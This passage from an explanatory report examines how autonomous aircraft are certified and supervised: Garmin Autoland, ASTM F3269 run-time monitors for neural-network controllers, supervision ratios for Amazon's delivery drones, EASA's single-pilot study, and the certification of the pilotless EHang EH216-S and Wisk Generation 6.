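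This fallback depends on controllers. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system* describes Autoland as a certified emergency mode with hard limits, especially in handling other traffic, closed runways and rerouting instructions from controllers. Autoland announces where it will land, and people have to arrange everything else around that landing. That is acceptable for a rare emergency, but controllers couldn't clear the way for every landing of a large unmanned fleet.

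Garmin Autoland received its first approval in 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). Its first approval for a twin-engine jet, the HondaJet Elite II, came in February 2026 (AIN, 2026, *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market*). In September, the FAA and EASA approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) describes the system's purpose as landing the airplane after the pilot is incapacitated. None of these approvals allows the airplane to take off without a pilot.

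Because the system is meant for emergencies, it can be less reliable than one used for routine landings. If the only pilot is unconscious and no passenger can fly, the alternative is almost certainly a fatal crash. A system that landed safely nine times out of ten would save most of the people on board in these emergencies. It would be unacceptable for routine landings, because it would crash on about one flight in ten.

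Autoland also has an advantage over a drone's fallback because the emergency it handles, such as a pilot's heart attack, doesn't damage the autopilot. When a drone needs a fallback, the fault is usually in the aircraft itself, often in sensors, power supplies or software that the fallback also needs.

### The first emergency landing

Autoland's first reported use in a real emergency was on December 20, 2025, in Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure. The airplane was at 23,000 feet at the time, according to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*. The emergency systems engaged automatically, and Autoland landed the airplane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver without injuries. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according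 to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025).

AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated and that both had put on oxygen masks. After some initial confusion, according to AIN, they let the system finish the flight because they were flying on instruments in icing conditions over mountains. Garmin said the system had "performed as expected".

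It is debatable whether this counts as a false activation. The loss of pressure was real, and at that height it can make pilots pass out within minutes. But Autoland's standard radio message reports pilot incapacitation, which would have been wrong here. The system can't observe a pilot's health directly, so it infers incapacitation from a lack of response, and a pilot busy with an oxygen mask may not respond either. The mistake did little harm because landing near Denver was sensible anyway.

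The flight is good evidence that the whole sequence can work outside a test program, but one success is very little evidence of how often it will work. With 95% confidence, a single success rules out only a success rate below 5%. Two conscious pilots were also watching and could have taken over.

The evidence on false activations is better. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counted only one recorded real-world activation among the more than 2,500 aircraft that had the system by October 2026. Unwanted activations therefore seem rare, although pilots may not report those they cancel within seconds. This record can't show how many incapacitated pilots the system would save, because the system hasn't yet landed an airplane for one.

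### A simple monitor for complex software

Autoland takes over from a pilot who has stopped responding. A run-time monitor handles bad commands from software that is still running. Such a monitor matters most for neural networks, because developers can't trace a network's behavior to requirements the way DO-178C expects.

The industry standard F3269, from ASTM (2021), describes how to build such a monitor into an aircraft. Its term for the software that nobody has fully verified is the "complex function". The arrangement works as follows:

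1. The complex function, such as a neural network that steers a drone, produces a command.
2. An input manager supplies the monitor with sensor data reliable enough for a safety decision.
3. The safety monitor checks the complex function's behavior, its effect on the aircraft, or both.
4. If the monitor finds that the function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft toward an unsafe state, a switch disconnects it.
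5. A recovery function takes control and carries out a simpler maneuver, such as a climb, a turn away from a boundary or a landing.

The developers can then focus on verifying the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which can be far simpler than a neural network. ASTM allows this method to replace or supplement verification of the complex function during development. The standard's appendices include examples with a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts a drone's flight controls.

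The standard came from NASA research on small drones between 2015 and 2017, which combined separate monitors for collisions with the ground, geofences and forced landings. According to NASA, the FAA responded that the team had found "the golden ring for certifying autonomy", and ASTM published the first version in October 2017.

Later NASA flight tests described by Ancel (2024) used monitors to check a drone's autopilot, its distance from structures and whether it was following its planned flight. Another function estimated the risk of losing control. When the software detected a hazard, it sent the drone commands to avoid it. Distance to a building can be measured, but the risk of losing control is estimated with a model that someone has to verify.

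### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The best-known monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has flown on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. It protects the airplane if its human pilot passes out in a hard turn or loses track of the ground. Its computer continually predicts the path the airplane would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system carries out the maneuver and then returns control to the pilot.

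In 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn over Arizona and was diving toward the desert while his instructor called on him to recover. Its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. These are strong cases because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has almost no other way to survive.

Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so nuisance activations were a central concern in the design. A system that pulled up too early would spoil training and could be dangerous in combat, and pilots would switch it off. The developers therefore put doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot ahead of preventing collisions. The system waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This makes nuisance activations rarer but leaves a smaller margin for errors in the map or the airplane's estimated position.

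Saves are much easier to count than nuisance activations. The Air Force has good reason to study a dive that almost killed someone, but an unnecessary pull-up may only annoy the pilot. A list of saves therefore can't show how often the system interferes unnecessarily, and calculating a success rate also requires counting the crashes the system should have prevented.

### Can a verified monitor make up for an unverified controller?

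Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) boldly claims that an architecture with monitors can ensure that any surprises left in a learned component have no effect on safety. If this is right, regulators could approve a neural network for a critical task without understanding how it works.

A state is recoverable if the recovery function can still bring the aircraft to safety from it. If a flight begins in a recoverable state, and the monitor always switches to the recovery function before the aircraft leaves the last recoverable state, the aircraft can never reach an unrecoverable one, whatever the neural network does. Mathematicians can prove parts of this argument, and Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024) at NASA worked on a formal verification of the switching design. They describe the design as an emerging way to bring AI and other unverified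 software into aircraft operations.

Such a proof assumes that the monitor receives correct information and that the recovery function works. In practice, both assumptions occasionally fail, so the neural network's own error rate still matters. Suppose the recovery function fails once in 1,000 times. If the network makes a dangerous mistake every hour, the drone will crash about once in 1,000 hours, compared with about once in a million hours if the network makes one every 1,000 hours. A regulator therefore still needs evidence of how often the network will make dangerous mistakes. This calculation also assumes that the network and its safeguards fail independently, which they won't if they share a faulty sensor.

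The argument also holds only if "safe" can be expressed as limits that a simple device can measure. This is possible for altitude, speed, bank angle and distance from a boundary, but much harder for a landing site that must be free of people. A monitor that checks whether a neural network has missed a child on the lawn must itself detect children, and the best way to do that may be another neural network. Developers could use a cruder test, such as refusing to land if a heat camera shows anything warm. But on a hot day the test could miss a child who is no warmer than the paving, and a sunlit doormat could stop the delivery.

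Monitors can also trigger conflicting responses. For example, a drone may be about to cross its geofence when the turn that would keep it inside leads toward a helicopter. NASA's researchers needed rules for when safety takes priority over the mission, and when protecting human life takes priority over saving the aircraft. Formal verification can show that software follows these priorities, but not that they are right for every emergency.

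Sometimes no safe action remains after a failure. If a drone loses its motors above a crowded square, too low for its parachute to open, even a perfect monitor would have no safe fallback to trigger. Designers can prevent this only by making the monitor act earlier, while everything still works, to keep the drone high enough for the parachute or within gliding distance of open ground throughout the flight. A dense city may have no route that allows this.

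## How much credit a supervisor on the ground deserves

When the automatic safeguards fail or miss a problem, the last safeguard is often a person on the ground. A safety assessment should count that person only to the extent that they prevent crashes, and researchers can measure this. For a rescue to succeed, the command link must work, and the supervisor must notice the problem and send the right command in time. Suppose the link works in 99% of emergencies, the supervisor notices 90% of those, and responds correctly and in time to 80% of the ones they notice:

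0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.71

A drone that would otherwise crash once in 1,000 hours would then crash about once in 3,500 hours. That is a real benefit, but well short of the tenfold reduction in risk that one point represents in the European method. To earn that point, the supervisor would have to save nine out of ten drones that would otherwise crash.

### Twenty drones and one pilot

Amazon planned for one pilot to operate up to 20 of its MK27-2 drones at once. The Air Line Pilots Association and four individuals questioned whether this was safe. The union argued that even with extensive automation, the pilot has to track every drone's path and systems, along with traffic and obstacles, in both normal flight and emergencies. It wanted the FAA to study whether one pilot could do this before writing any criteria. The Small UAV Coalition asked for criteria that would allow more than 20 drones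 per pilot.

The FAA replied that Amazon would have to pass the reliability flights and the failure tests at the highest ratio, without relying on exceptional skill or alertness. It didn't commit to a separate study.

The union also wanted the chance that a pilot would have to help several drones at once to be "extremely remote". In FAA guidance for small airplanes, an extremely remote failure is not expected during the life of one airplane but may happen a few times across all airplanes of that type. The FAA set no figure for Amazon and said the required reliability would depend on the concept of operations.

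How often two drones need help at once depends heavily on how often each one does. Suppose each drone needs help once in 100 hours, at random, and the pilot spends two minutes on each case. Twenty drones produce one case every five hours. While the pilot handles it, the chance that one of the other 19 also needs help is:

19 × (2/60) / 100 ≈ 0.006

Such overlaps would happen about once in 790 hours of supervision. If each drone needed help only once in 1,000 hours, the overlaps would be a hundred times rarer.

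The union's examples, interference with satellite navigation and gusts beyond the drones' limits, don't fit this calculation because either could affect all 20 drones at once. If the supervisor spent two minutes on each drone, the last would wait 38 minutes. Making ordinary faults in individual drones rarer wouldn't prevent this.

The FAA's test is a sensible check on the ratio, but it includes far fewer hours of supervision than of flight. If one pilot always has 20 drones in the air, 3,000 drone hours take only 150 hours of supervision. By the 3/n rule, a test of that length with no breakdowns in supervision can't rule out a rate of one every 50 hours. At the first rate above, there is also about an 83% chance that no two drones would need help at once during the test. The deliberate failure tests add some difficult moments, but the pilots probably know that something is about to fail.

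The FAA also required the pilot to be able to end any drone's flight safely and to redirect a drone around a moving hazard. Honeywell, an aircraft electronics maker, wanted to let an automatic system do either job. The FAA refused because the pilot is directly responsible for the operation and must be able to command whatever safety requires. That is a reason to give the pilot the controls, but it isn't evidence that someone with 20 drones would use them in time. The pilot's timing matters because the FAA cited the ability to redirect a drone when it declined to require collision-avoidance equipment.

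### Experiments on watching and taking over

Research on people monitoring other machines gives some idea of how well a supervisor will perform. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), 25 servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and had to respond whenever it made a double step, which it did 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one.

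Software alarms make a drone supervisor's job easier, but only for problems the software recognizes. The supervisor has to spot any other problem by watching a screen that usually shows nothing wrong, and months may pass between real emergencies. A human is most valuable as a safeguard against these unrecognized problems, but they are also the ones a bored supervisor is most likely to miss.

After noticing an alarm, a supervisor still needs time to respond. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At its top cruising speed, Amazon's drone would travel about 140 meters in 4.6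 seconds and 800 meters in 26 seconds.

These drivers faced no emergency, so they had little reason to hurry. But each was responsible for only one car and was already sitting in it, while a drone supervisor may first have to work out which of 20 aircraft is in trouble and what is around it.

The number of vehicles also matters. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirected them to new targets in flight. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

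This result does not set a limit of about 12 drones per person, because the missiles needed frequent decisions, while a delivery drone may need none on most flights. Automation can also make a supervisor's job easier. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005), 36 licensed pilots flew one or two simulated drones while searching for targets and watching for system faults. An autopilot and audible alerts each improved their overall performance. A ratio such as 20 to 1 therefore means little unless we also know how often each aircraft needs attention, for how long, and how many could need it at once.

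### Europe's study of flying with one pilot in cruise

Airlines have long experience with two people supervising a highly automated aircraft. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other stays at the controls. EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace center NLR, of whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit.

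In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that flying with one pilot could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The experiments had one pilot at the controls for periods of 150 minutes, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and hear a briefing. The researchers then compared how one pilot and two would cope with situations ranging from routine radio calls to an engine failure.

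In the A320 experiment, pilots rated their workload in quiet flight as comfortable or lower, but they were bored. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A second pilot in the cockpit would usually notice a colleague falling asleep. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They report finding no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might arrive too late, and a cargo flight may have no cabin crew.

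The sleeping pilot is also a slow backup. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. Current European guidance on short cockpit naps allows 20 minutes for recovery, but participants in the A350 experiment found it hard to wait a fixed period when something had gone wrong. Several considered it unrealistic, especially if the captain was the one waking up. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet would leave the sleeper as little as 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

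A pilot flying alone also loses the other pilot's cross-checks. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they went through the decision together. The researchers found no technology or procedure that could fully replace this check. The pilot at the controls would also have to stay seated for 150 minutes, while healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

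Some results were more favorable. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had recently been resting. But the resting pilot was awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, so the experiment didn't test the hardest case, a fire that starts while one pilot is still resting. The A320 experiment also had few participants, and manufacturers hadn't disclosed the details of the systems they planned to use in place of the second pilot. The study therefore doesn't show that flying with one pilot in cruise can never be safe enough.

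EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits. It will first focus on new cockpit technology for flights with two pilots, and will consider smaller crews only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. This is a cautious way to find out how much a human contributes, because the second pilot is still there if the technology fails.

The study is also relevant to drones, because a supervisor watching a quiet screen alone can fall asleep too, and an operator that relies on that person needs some way to notice. A supervisor busy with one aircraft is also like the sleeping pilot, because they have to catch up on what has happened to a second aircraft before they can intervene.

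### Supervisors without pilot certificates

The proposed Part 108 would divide the pilot's job between two positions. The FAA says the operations supervisor would have final authority over safety and make sure that staff have the right training and that flights comply with the rules. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither position would require a pilot certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a training company, supervisors could qualify through training, experience or expertise.

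Flight coordinators would need five hours of experience with the type of drone they oversee, according to DroneXL's *The FAA Forgot About You in Part 108* (2025). SkyTrade reports that an operator would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions require one. If that reading is right, some flights could have nobody assigned to intervene. The FAA would decide case by case whether an operator could fly multiple drones.

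This is a large change from the Amazon case, where the FAA expected test pilots to hold certificates under the rules for conventional pilots. Good results with those pilots would be weak evidence of how well coordinators with no certificate and a few hours' experience would perform.

Coordinators would send high-level commands through a simplified interface instead of flying the drone by hand. The FAA argues for this approach on the grounds that the industry already relies on technology. Simple commands also need less training, and an automatic system can refuse a dangerous one. A person who takes manual control of a distant drone, with delayed video and little recent practice, could easily make matters worse.

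Many operators disagreed. In comments summarized in DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), they argued that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. A coalition that included Pilot Institute and the Drone Service Provider Alliance proposed a separate regulatory path for low-risk flights. A certificated pilot would fly manually or use a simple programmed route, with one pilot per aircraft unless the FAA granted a waiver. Pilots would need to pass an extra written test and have 10 hours of experience with each type of drone. They could work no more than 10 hours a day and fly for no more than eight.

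The coalition wants to keep most of Part 108 for automated flights, so the two approaches could coexist. Its limits on working hours address fatigue, and its default of one aircraft per pilot avoids the problem of simultaneous emergencies. It says operators have flown safely this way for years under waivers, but DroneXL's account gives no crash rate or number of flights.

The coalition also wants these drones to be exempt from the new airworthiness requirements because a human is in control. This gives the pilot too much credit. A skilled pilot may steer a damaged drone away from a road, but can't repair a failed motor or control a drone after the link is lost. The coalition itself relies on automation when it defends the use of ordinary radio frequencies, because it points out that a drone can return home automatically if interference cuts the link.

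### Rescuing an aircraft or answering for it

People often use "human oversight" for a pilot on the ground who can turn a drone away from a helicopter, a manager who can ground the fleet and an executive who is legally responsible for it. Of the three, only the pilot can prevent an imminent collision, and only with enough time. A drone and a helicopter approaching each other at 96 meters per second close a one-kilometer gap in about 10 seconds. The right command may prevent a collision if the pilot sends it after five seconds, but 12 seconds is too late.

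An applicant that wants credit for rescues should therefore measure them under realistic conditions: late in a quiet shift, with ordinary staff, at the highest ratio of drones to supervisors, and with several drones in trouble at once. It should count failures as well as successes, because calculating how often supervisors save an aircraft requires both. Service records could help, but the FAA's summary of what operators would report under Part 108 lists unplanned landings and losses of control, not successful interventions.

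A person who can only stop further use deserves a different kind of credit, for limiting how many people a fault can hurt. Suppose a company makes 2,000 deliveries a day and a faulty software update causes one flight in 100 to crash. If nobody intervenes, about 20 drones will crash that day. A manager who grounds the fleet after the third crash can prevent most of the harm, provided the drones already in the air can land safely. But this doesn't make the first flight after the update any safer. The evidence for this kind of credit would be how quickly the company recognizes a pattern of crashes and how quickly it can land every drone.

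Making a supervisor legally responsible for flights improves safety mostly before takeoff. An operations supervisor who may lose their job over a crash has good reason to insist on maintenance, reject a risky route or cancel flights when the weather looks doubtful. Those decisions can prevent accidents, and a company can document them. But the supervisor may be at home asleep when a motor fails, so the company can't also count the supervisor as a safeguard once something goes wrong in flight.

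## The EHang EH216-S, a passenger aircraft certified without a pilot

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is an electric aircraft with 16 rotors that takes off vertically and carries up to two passengers. With no pilot on board, the passengers depend entirely on automation and ground staff. In October 2023, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) gave the design a type certificate, which EHang describes as the world's first for an aircraft of this kind. Almost three years later, the company was still waiting for permission to sell tickets to the Chinese public.

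### A set of requirements for one aircraft

The CAAC accepted EHang's application in January 2021. China had no standards for passenger aircraft without a pilot, so the regulator wrote special conditions for this one design, much as the FAA does for drones under section 21.17(b), and issued them in February 2022. *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), a paper China presented to ICAO's assembly, includes the full English text as an attachment.

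According to EHang's *Airworthiness Certification Process*, a timeline on the company's website, the final test flights ended in August 2023. The CAAC issued the type certificate two months later, 33 months after accepting the application. Amazon waited more than four years just for the FAA's final criteria. Paperwork and staff changes caused much of the delay in the FAA's program, so the difference doesn't by itself suggest that the Chinese review was lax. The CAAC then issued an airworthiness certificate and, in March 2024, a production certificate. In March 2025, it gave the first operator certificates to companies that fly the EH216-S.

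The special conditions cover a fully electric aircraft with at most two seats, a takeoff weight under 650 kilograms and an unpressurized cabin. It steers by changing the speeds of its rotors. A newspaper report, 大皖新闻's *活力中国调研行* (2026), gives the EH216-S's top speed as 130 km/h and its range as about 30 kilometers. At top speed, a 650-kilogram aircraft has a kinetic energy of about 310,000 foot-pounds, more than 12 times the limit for drones that qualify for the FAA's durability and reliability testing.

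The Chinese approval also covers more of the system than the FAA's drone certificates, which leave the control station and command link outside the approved design. The CAAC treats the aircraft, ground station and links as one system, and the flight manual must list every approved part number and software version of the ground station. EHang can't replace the station as easily as an American drone company can, but the station has to meet the same system safety clause as the aircraft.

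### How the clauses divide up the pilot's work

| The pilot's task | Clause | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the planned route | F060, J035 | The aircraft follows the flight plan by itself, without depending on the command link |
| Avoid flying too fast or maneuvering too hard | F020 | Automatic protection in every phase of flight |
| Stay in the permitted area | F015 | A design in which no possible failure takes the aircraft outside |
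| Cope with failures | F010, E010 | Limits on how likely failures may be, and no need for immediate help from the ground after a propulsion failure |
| Continue safely without radio contact | H020, H025 | Backup links, and an aircraft that can fly on alone if they fail |
| Watch for traffic, obstacles and bad weather | F075 | Automatic detection and avoidance |
| Inform and instruct passengers | F070, J025 | Voice contact with the ground, cabin cameras, signs and warnings |
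| Take over by hand | J040 | Ground staff who can direct the aircraft within set limits |

The special conditions define three flight envelopes. The normal envelope covers everyday flying, reaching the edge of the operating envelope triggers warnings, and the limit envelope is the furthest the design or its automatic protection allows. For example, an aircraft might normally fly at up to 100 km/h and trigger a warning at 115 km/h, and automatic protection might stop it from going above 130 km/h. The special conditions require the aircraft to be controllable throughout the limit envelope. Within the operating envelope, controlling it must not require exceptional skill or alertness.

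When ground staff fly the aircraft manually, the system must keep their commands within the aircraft's flight limits. This protects passengers from a confused operator, but it also prevents ground staff from exceeding the limits in an emergency, as a pilot on board often can. For example, a pilot about to hit a hill may pull up harder than the limits allow and accept some damage. The EH216-S's automatic avoidance system isn't allowed to exceed the limits either. If a faulty sensor gave wrong data to the system that enforces the limits, as happened with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, ground staff could be unable to correct the mistake.

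The system safety clause, F010, requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure, that hazardous failures be "extremely remote", and that major failures be "remote". The FAA uses the same terms for airliners but attaches a number to each, such as one in a billion flight hours for the strictest. The special conditions contain no numbers and don't define the failure classes. Under the FAA's airliner definition, a catastrophe involves two or more deaths, so a crash that killed a lone passenger might not count as catastrophic. The CAAC probably didn't accept that reading, but the special conditions leave the question to the means of compliance.

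Under the CAAC's rules for the EH216-S, keeping the other motors working after a propulsion failure must not require immediate action from the ground. Section 25.903 of the US rules sets a similar requirement for airliners and their crews. The CAAC still expects people to help with slower problems, since it requires the ground station to warn them of unsafe conditions in time to take corrective action.

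The clause on the permitted area is stricter than the system safety clause. It covers any possible failure of the aircraft's own systems or of external systems that support the flight, presumably including satellite navigation. No applicant could prove compliance for literally every possible failure, so the CAAC must have accepted some remaining probability of a breach, but the text doesn't specify it.

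The CAAC requires a backup for the command link, and if the link runs over commercial mobile networks, the two connections must use different providers. Two providers may still share a mast or a power supply, so one failure could cut both connections. The CAAC also requires the aircraft to keep flying and handle the situation without a link. This requirement does more for safety than the backup, unless the aircraft meets a problem that only a person could solve.

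The detect-and-avoid clause lists three dangers: terrain and obstacles, weather beyond the aircraft's limits, and other unmanned aircraft that come too close. In the English translation, the list omits crewed aircraft such as helicopters. This may be a translation error, since the clause begins with a general duty to avoid "potential conflicts and other dangers". Read literally, though, the list would let EHang rely on route planning and air traffic procedures to stay clear of helicopters. The weather requirement exempts aircraft shown to be unlikely to meet such weather, and an aircraft making a short flight near its base might qualify.

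The CAAC also considered what passengers would need without a crew. Passengers and the ground station must be able to call each other, and the system must answer calls automatically. Ground staff must be able to see inside the cabin. A fire extinguisher must be within the passengers' reach, because nobody else can use it. The links must have backups, except for video. But if every link failed, passengers could not talk to the ground station.

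No clause in the special conditions specifically requires the aircraft to find a clear place for an emergency landing. A person standing on a landing site might count as an obstacle under the detect-and-avoid clause, and the flight manual must describe what happens after a lost link or a loss of control from the ground. The aircraft must also protect passengers in an emergency landing well enough for them to get out. A pilot who loses power over a city can look for an empty sports field, but the special conditions don't specify what would make that choice on the EH216-S. The safest approach is to fly only where a suitable landing place is always within reach, and whether the aircraft does so depends on its operating limits.

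### Tests without published results

The regulator set the special conditions, but most public information about how the aircraft performed comes from EHang. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China's Civil Aviation Administration Grants Type Certificate to EHang* lists the tests the company reported. EHang conducted laboratory tests of structural strength, crash behavior, flame resistance and gas toxicity. Other tests covered the command links, the ground station, electromagnetic interference, and the aircraft's performance and stability in flight. The company also mentioned software simulation.

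These are sensible subjects, and they go well beyond the FAA's program for low-risk drones, which doesn't test whether passengers would survive a crash. But EHang's account doesn't include the number of test flights, the failures that occurred or the changes engineers made as a result. EHang also doesn't explain how testers cut the links or disabled motors, or which standard the software met. Outsiders can therefore see what the CAAC required but not by what margin the aircraft met it. The FAA is not much more open, since it left the required flight hours out of its criteria for Amazon's drone.

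EHang also cites the number of flights. *Ride the Future｜Passengers share* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports nearly 100,000 EH216-S flights in 23 countries. However, a Chinese business newspaper's report on EHang's second-quarter results, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (吴, 2026), gives the same total for the whole EH216 series, which includes a firefighting version. Neither report separates flights with passengers from empty ones or gives the number made after certification.

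Even on generous assumptions, the flight record falls far short of demonstrating airliner-level safety. If every flight lasted 14 minutes, long enough to cover 30 kilometers at top speed, 100,000 flights would take about 23,000 hours. If no serious failure occurred in that time, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 7,700 hours. Any claim that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable" must therefore rest almost entirely on the unpublished failure analysis.

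The gaps matter more as EHang seeks approval abroad. The company is promoting a "Fast Track" program that it hopes will cut the time other countries need for certification and commercial launch from years to months. 吴 reports that Sri Lanka is the first to join. A foreign regulator can reasonably skip tests that the CAAC has already supervised, but only if it sees the results, the failure analysis and the limits under which China approved the aircraft.

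### Fully certified, but not selling tickets

One of the certified operators is Hey Airlines, a joint venture between EHang and the city government of Hefei in eastern China. The company needed another approval to sell tickets to the public, although 闫 (2026), in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, wrote that its operator certificate and the aircraft's earlier approvals gave it all the qualifications it needed for passenger flights without a pilot.

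大皖新闻 reported that Hey Airlines was flying only invited customers and media when journalists visited in August 2026. The flights followed a fixed sightseeing route that began and ended at the same site in a Hefei park. The company planned to fly between two places once airspace conditions and its operating permits allowed, which suggests its current permission didn't cover such trips. The reports on the service don't give the certificate's limits on weather, altitude or the number of aircraft each person may supervise.

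Flying a short loop from a single site makes several of the hard problems easier. The operator can inspect the whole route, keep the landing pad clear and check the weather where the aircraft will fly. Good results would support more flights on the same loop but be weaker evidence for trips across a city, where the people and buildings under the route change and the nearest pad may be minutes away.

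Hey Airlines did not yet have approval to sell tickets, according to 吴, whose newspaper visited the same site in July, so the decision not to sell them was not only the company's. Jiang Chuanjin, its director of government and legal affairs, described the lack of ticket sales as the company's own precaution. He said an airworthiness certificate shows that a product meets its design requirements, while safe operation also depends on people, surroundings and management. The company had to develop staff training, insurance, maintenance standards and emergency plans from scratch, and wanted to test them on real passenger flights first, which is a good reason for a trial.

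EHang's timetable has also proved unreliable. In March 2026 it said that ticket sales would start that month, according to Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026). In August, it withdrew its revenue forecast of 600 million yuan for the year. Its founder and chief executive, Hu Huazhi, blamed the delay in Hefei on regulators' caution after a serious accident in late June involving a light sport airplane with a pilot on board. He told investors that EHang had no problem with demand, technology or safety. Caixin's reporting partly supports this explanation. It found that regulators had become more cautious toward the whole low-altitude industry, but didn't establish whether they also had questions about the EH216-S. EHang's chief financial officer said that rules and supporting arrangements for commercial passenger flights were still incomplete and that the starting date was highly uncertain.

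Flight counts for the trial are also hard to reconcile. In early August, 大皖新闻 reported a total of more than 3,000 for Hefei and Guangzhou, the other trial site. A month later, an EHang executive told 闫 that the company had completed more than 5,000 passenger flights in Hefei alone. The second figure may include flights that the first left out, or the first may have been out of date. A published flight log would resolve the discrepancy and show how often ground staff had to intervene.

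EHang flew the EH216-S publicly in Hong Kong for the first time on August 28, as 钛媒体's *亿航智能EH216-S完成香港公开首飞* reported, and was still preparing a commercial service there. It also hoped to obtain a commercial operating certificate in Thailand before the end of 2026. AIN's December industry review, *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), concluded that nobody had bought a ticket for an electric vertical-takeoff air taxi all year.

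### Wisk's Generation 6

The closest American counterpart is the Generation 6, a four-passenger electric air taxi from the California company Wisk. It first flew on December 16, 2025, without a pilot on board. The aircraft took off vertically, hovered and performed stabilized maneuvers, according to Australian Flying's *Wisk Completes First Flight of Generation 6 Autonomous eVTOL* (2026). Wisk has applied to the FAA for a type certificate for this model.

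New Atlas' *Zero-pilot eVTOL pushes to achieve feat never done before* describes Wisk's aircraft, which has no stick or pedals. One person on the ground would supervise up to three at a time, which Wisk argues would reduce costs and human error. Simultaneous requests for help would be much rarer than with the 20 drones per pilot that Amazon planned. If each aircraft needs two minutes of help once in 100 hours, at random, as in the earlier example, a supervisor with three aircraft would face two requests at once about every 50,000 hours, compared with every 790 hours for a supervisor with 20. A failure of satellite navigation could still affect all three aircraft at once, and each could be carrying up to four people.

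The Generation 6 flies by fixed rules and procedures instead of a trained neural network. Engineers can trace such software to written requirements, so Wisk avoids the hardest problem in certifying machine learning. But the aircraft can't solve problems in real time, as New Atlas points out. Someone has to foresee each emergency and write a procedure for it, or the supervisor has to help using a few high-level commands.

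Wisk aims for a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, in line with airliner standards. This implies a full failure analysis, since flight testing could not demonstrate such a low rate. Neither New Atlas nor Australian Flying gives the proposed certification basis. The FAA would probably have to use its special-class procedure, as it does for drones. The requirements for small delivery drones would be a poor model because they allow occasional crashes, on the grounds that each can do only limited harm. AIN reported in December that no electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, even one with a pilot, had yet received an FAA type certificate.

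Wisk's tests are still at an early stage. In October 2026, it opened a landing pad at the airport in Hollister, California, where it plans to practice landings without satellite navigation and in very poor visibility. According to a city filing cited in AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026), a helicopter with a pilot on board will first carry the sensors through basic takeoffs and landings until early 2027. The Generation 6 is due to start automatic hover tests sometime between late 2026 and early 2028, followed by harder maneuvers. Wisk called the pad "fully operational" but didn't say whether any aircraft had used it.

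Starting with a crewed helicopter lets engineers compare sensor readings with what the pilot sees, without relying on the sensors for safety. Joby, another air taxi company, similarly flew an automated Cessna cargo airplane across the United States with a safety pilot on board and an operator monitoring from the ground. Joby said the safety pilot made no control inputs on the eastbound crossing. One crossing proves little about reliability, but many such flights would show how often a pilot still had to step in. Flights of the EH216-S can't show this because it has no pilot on board.

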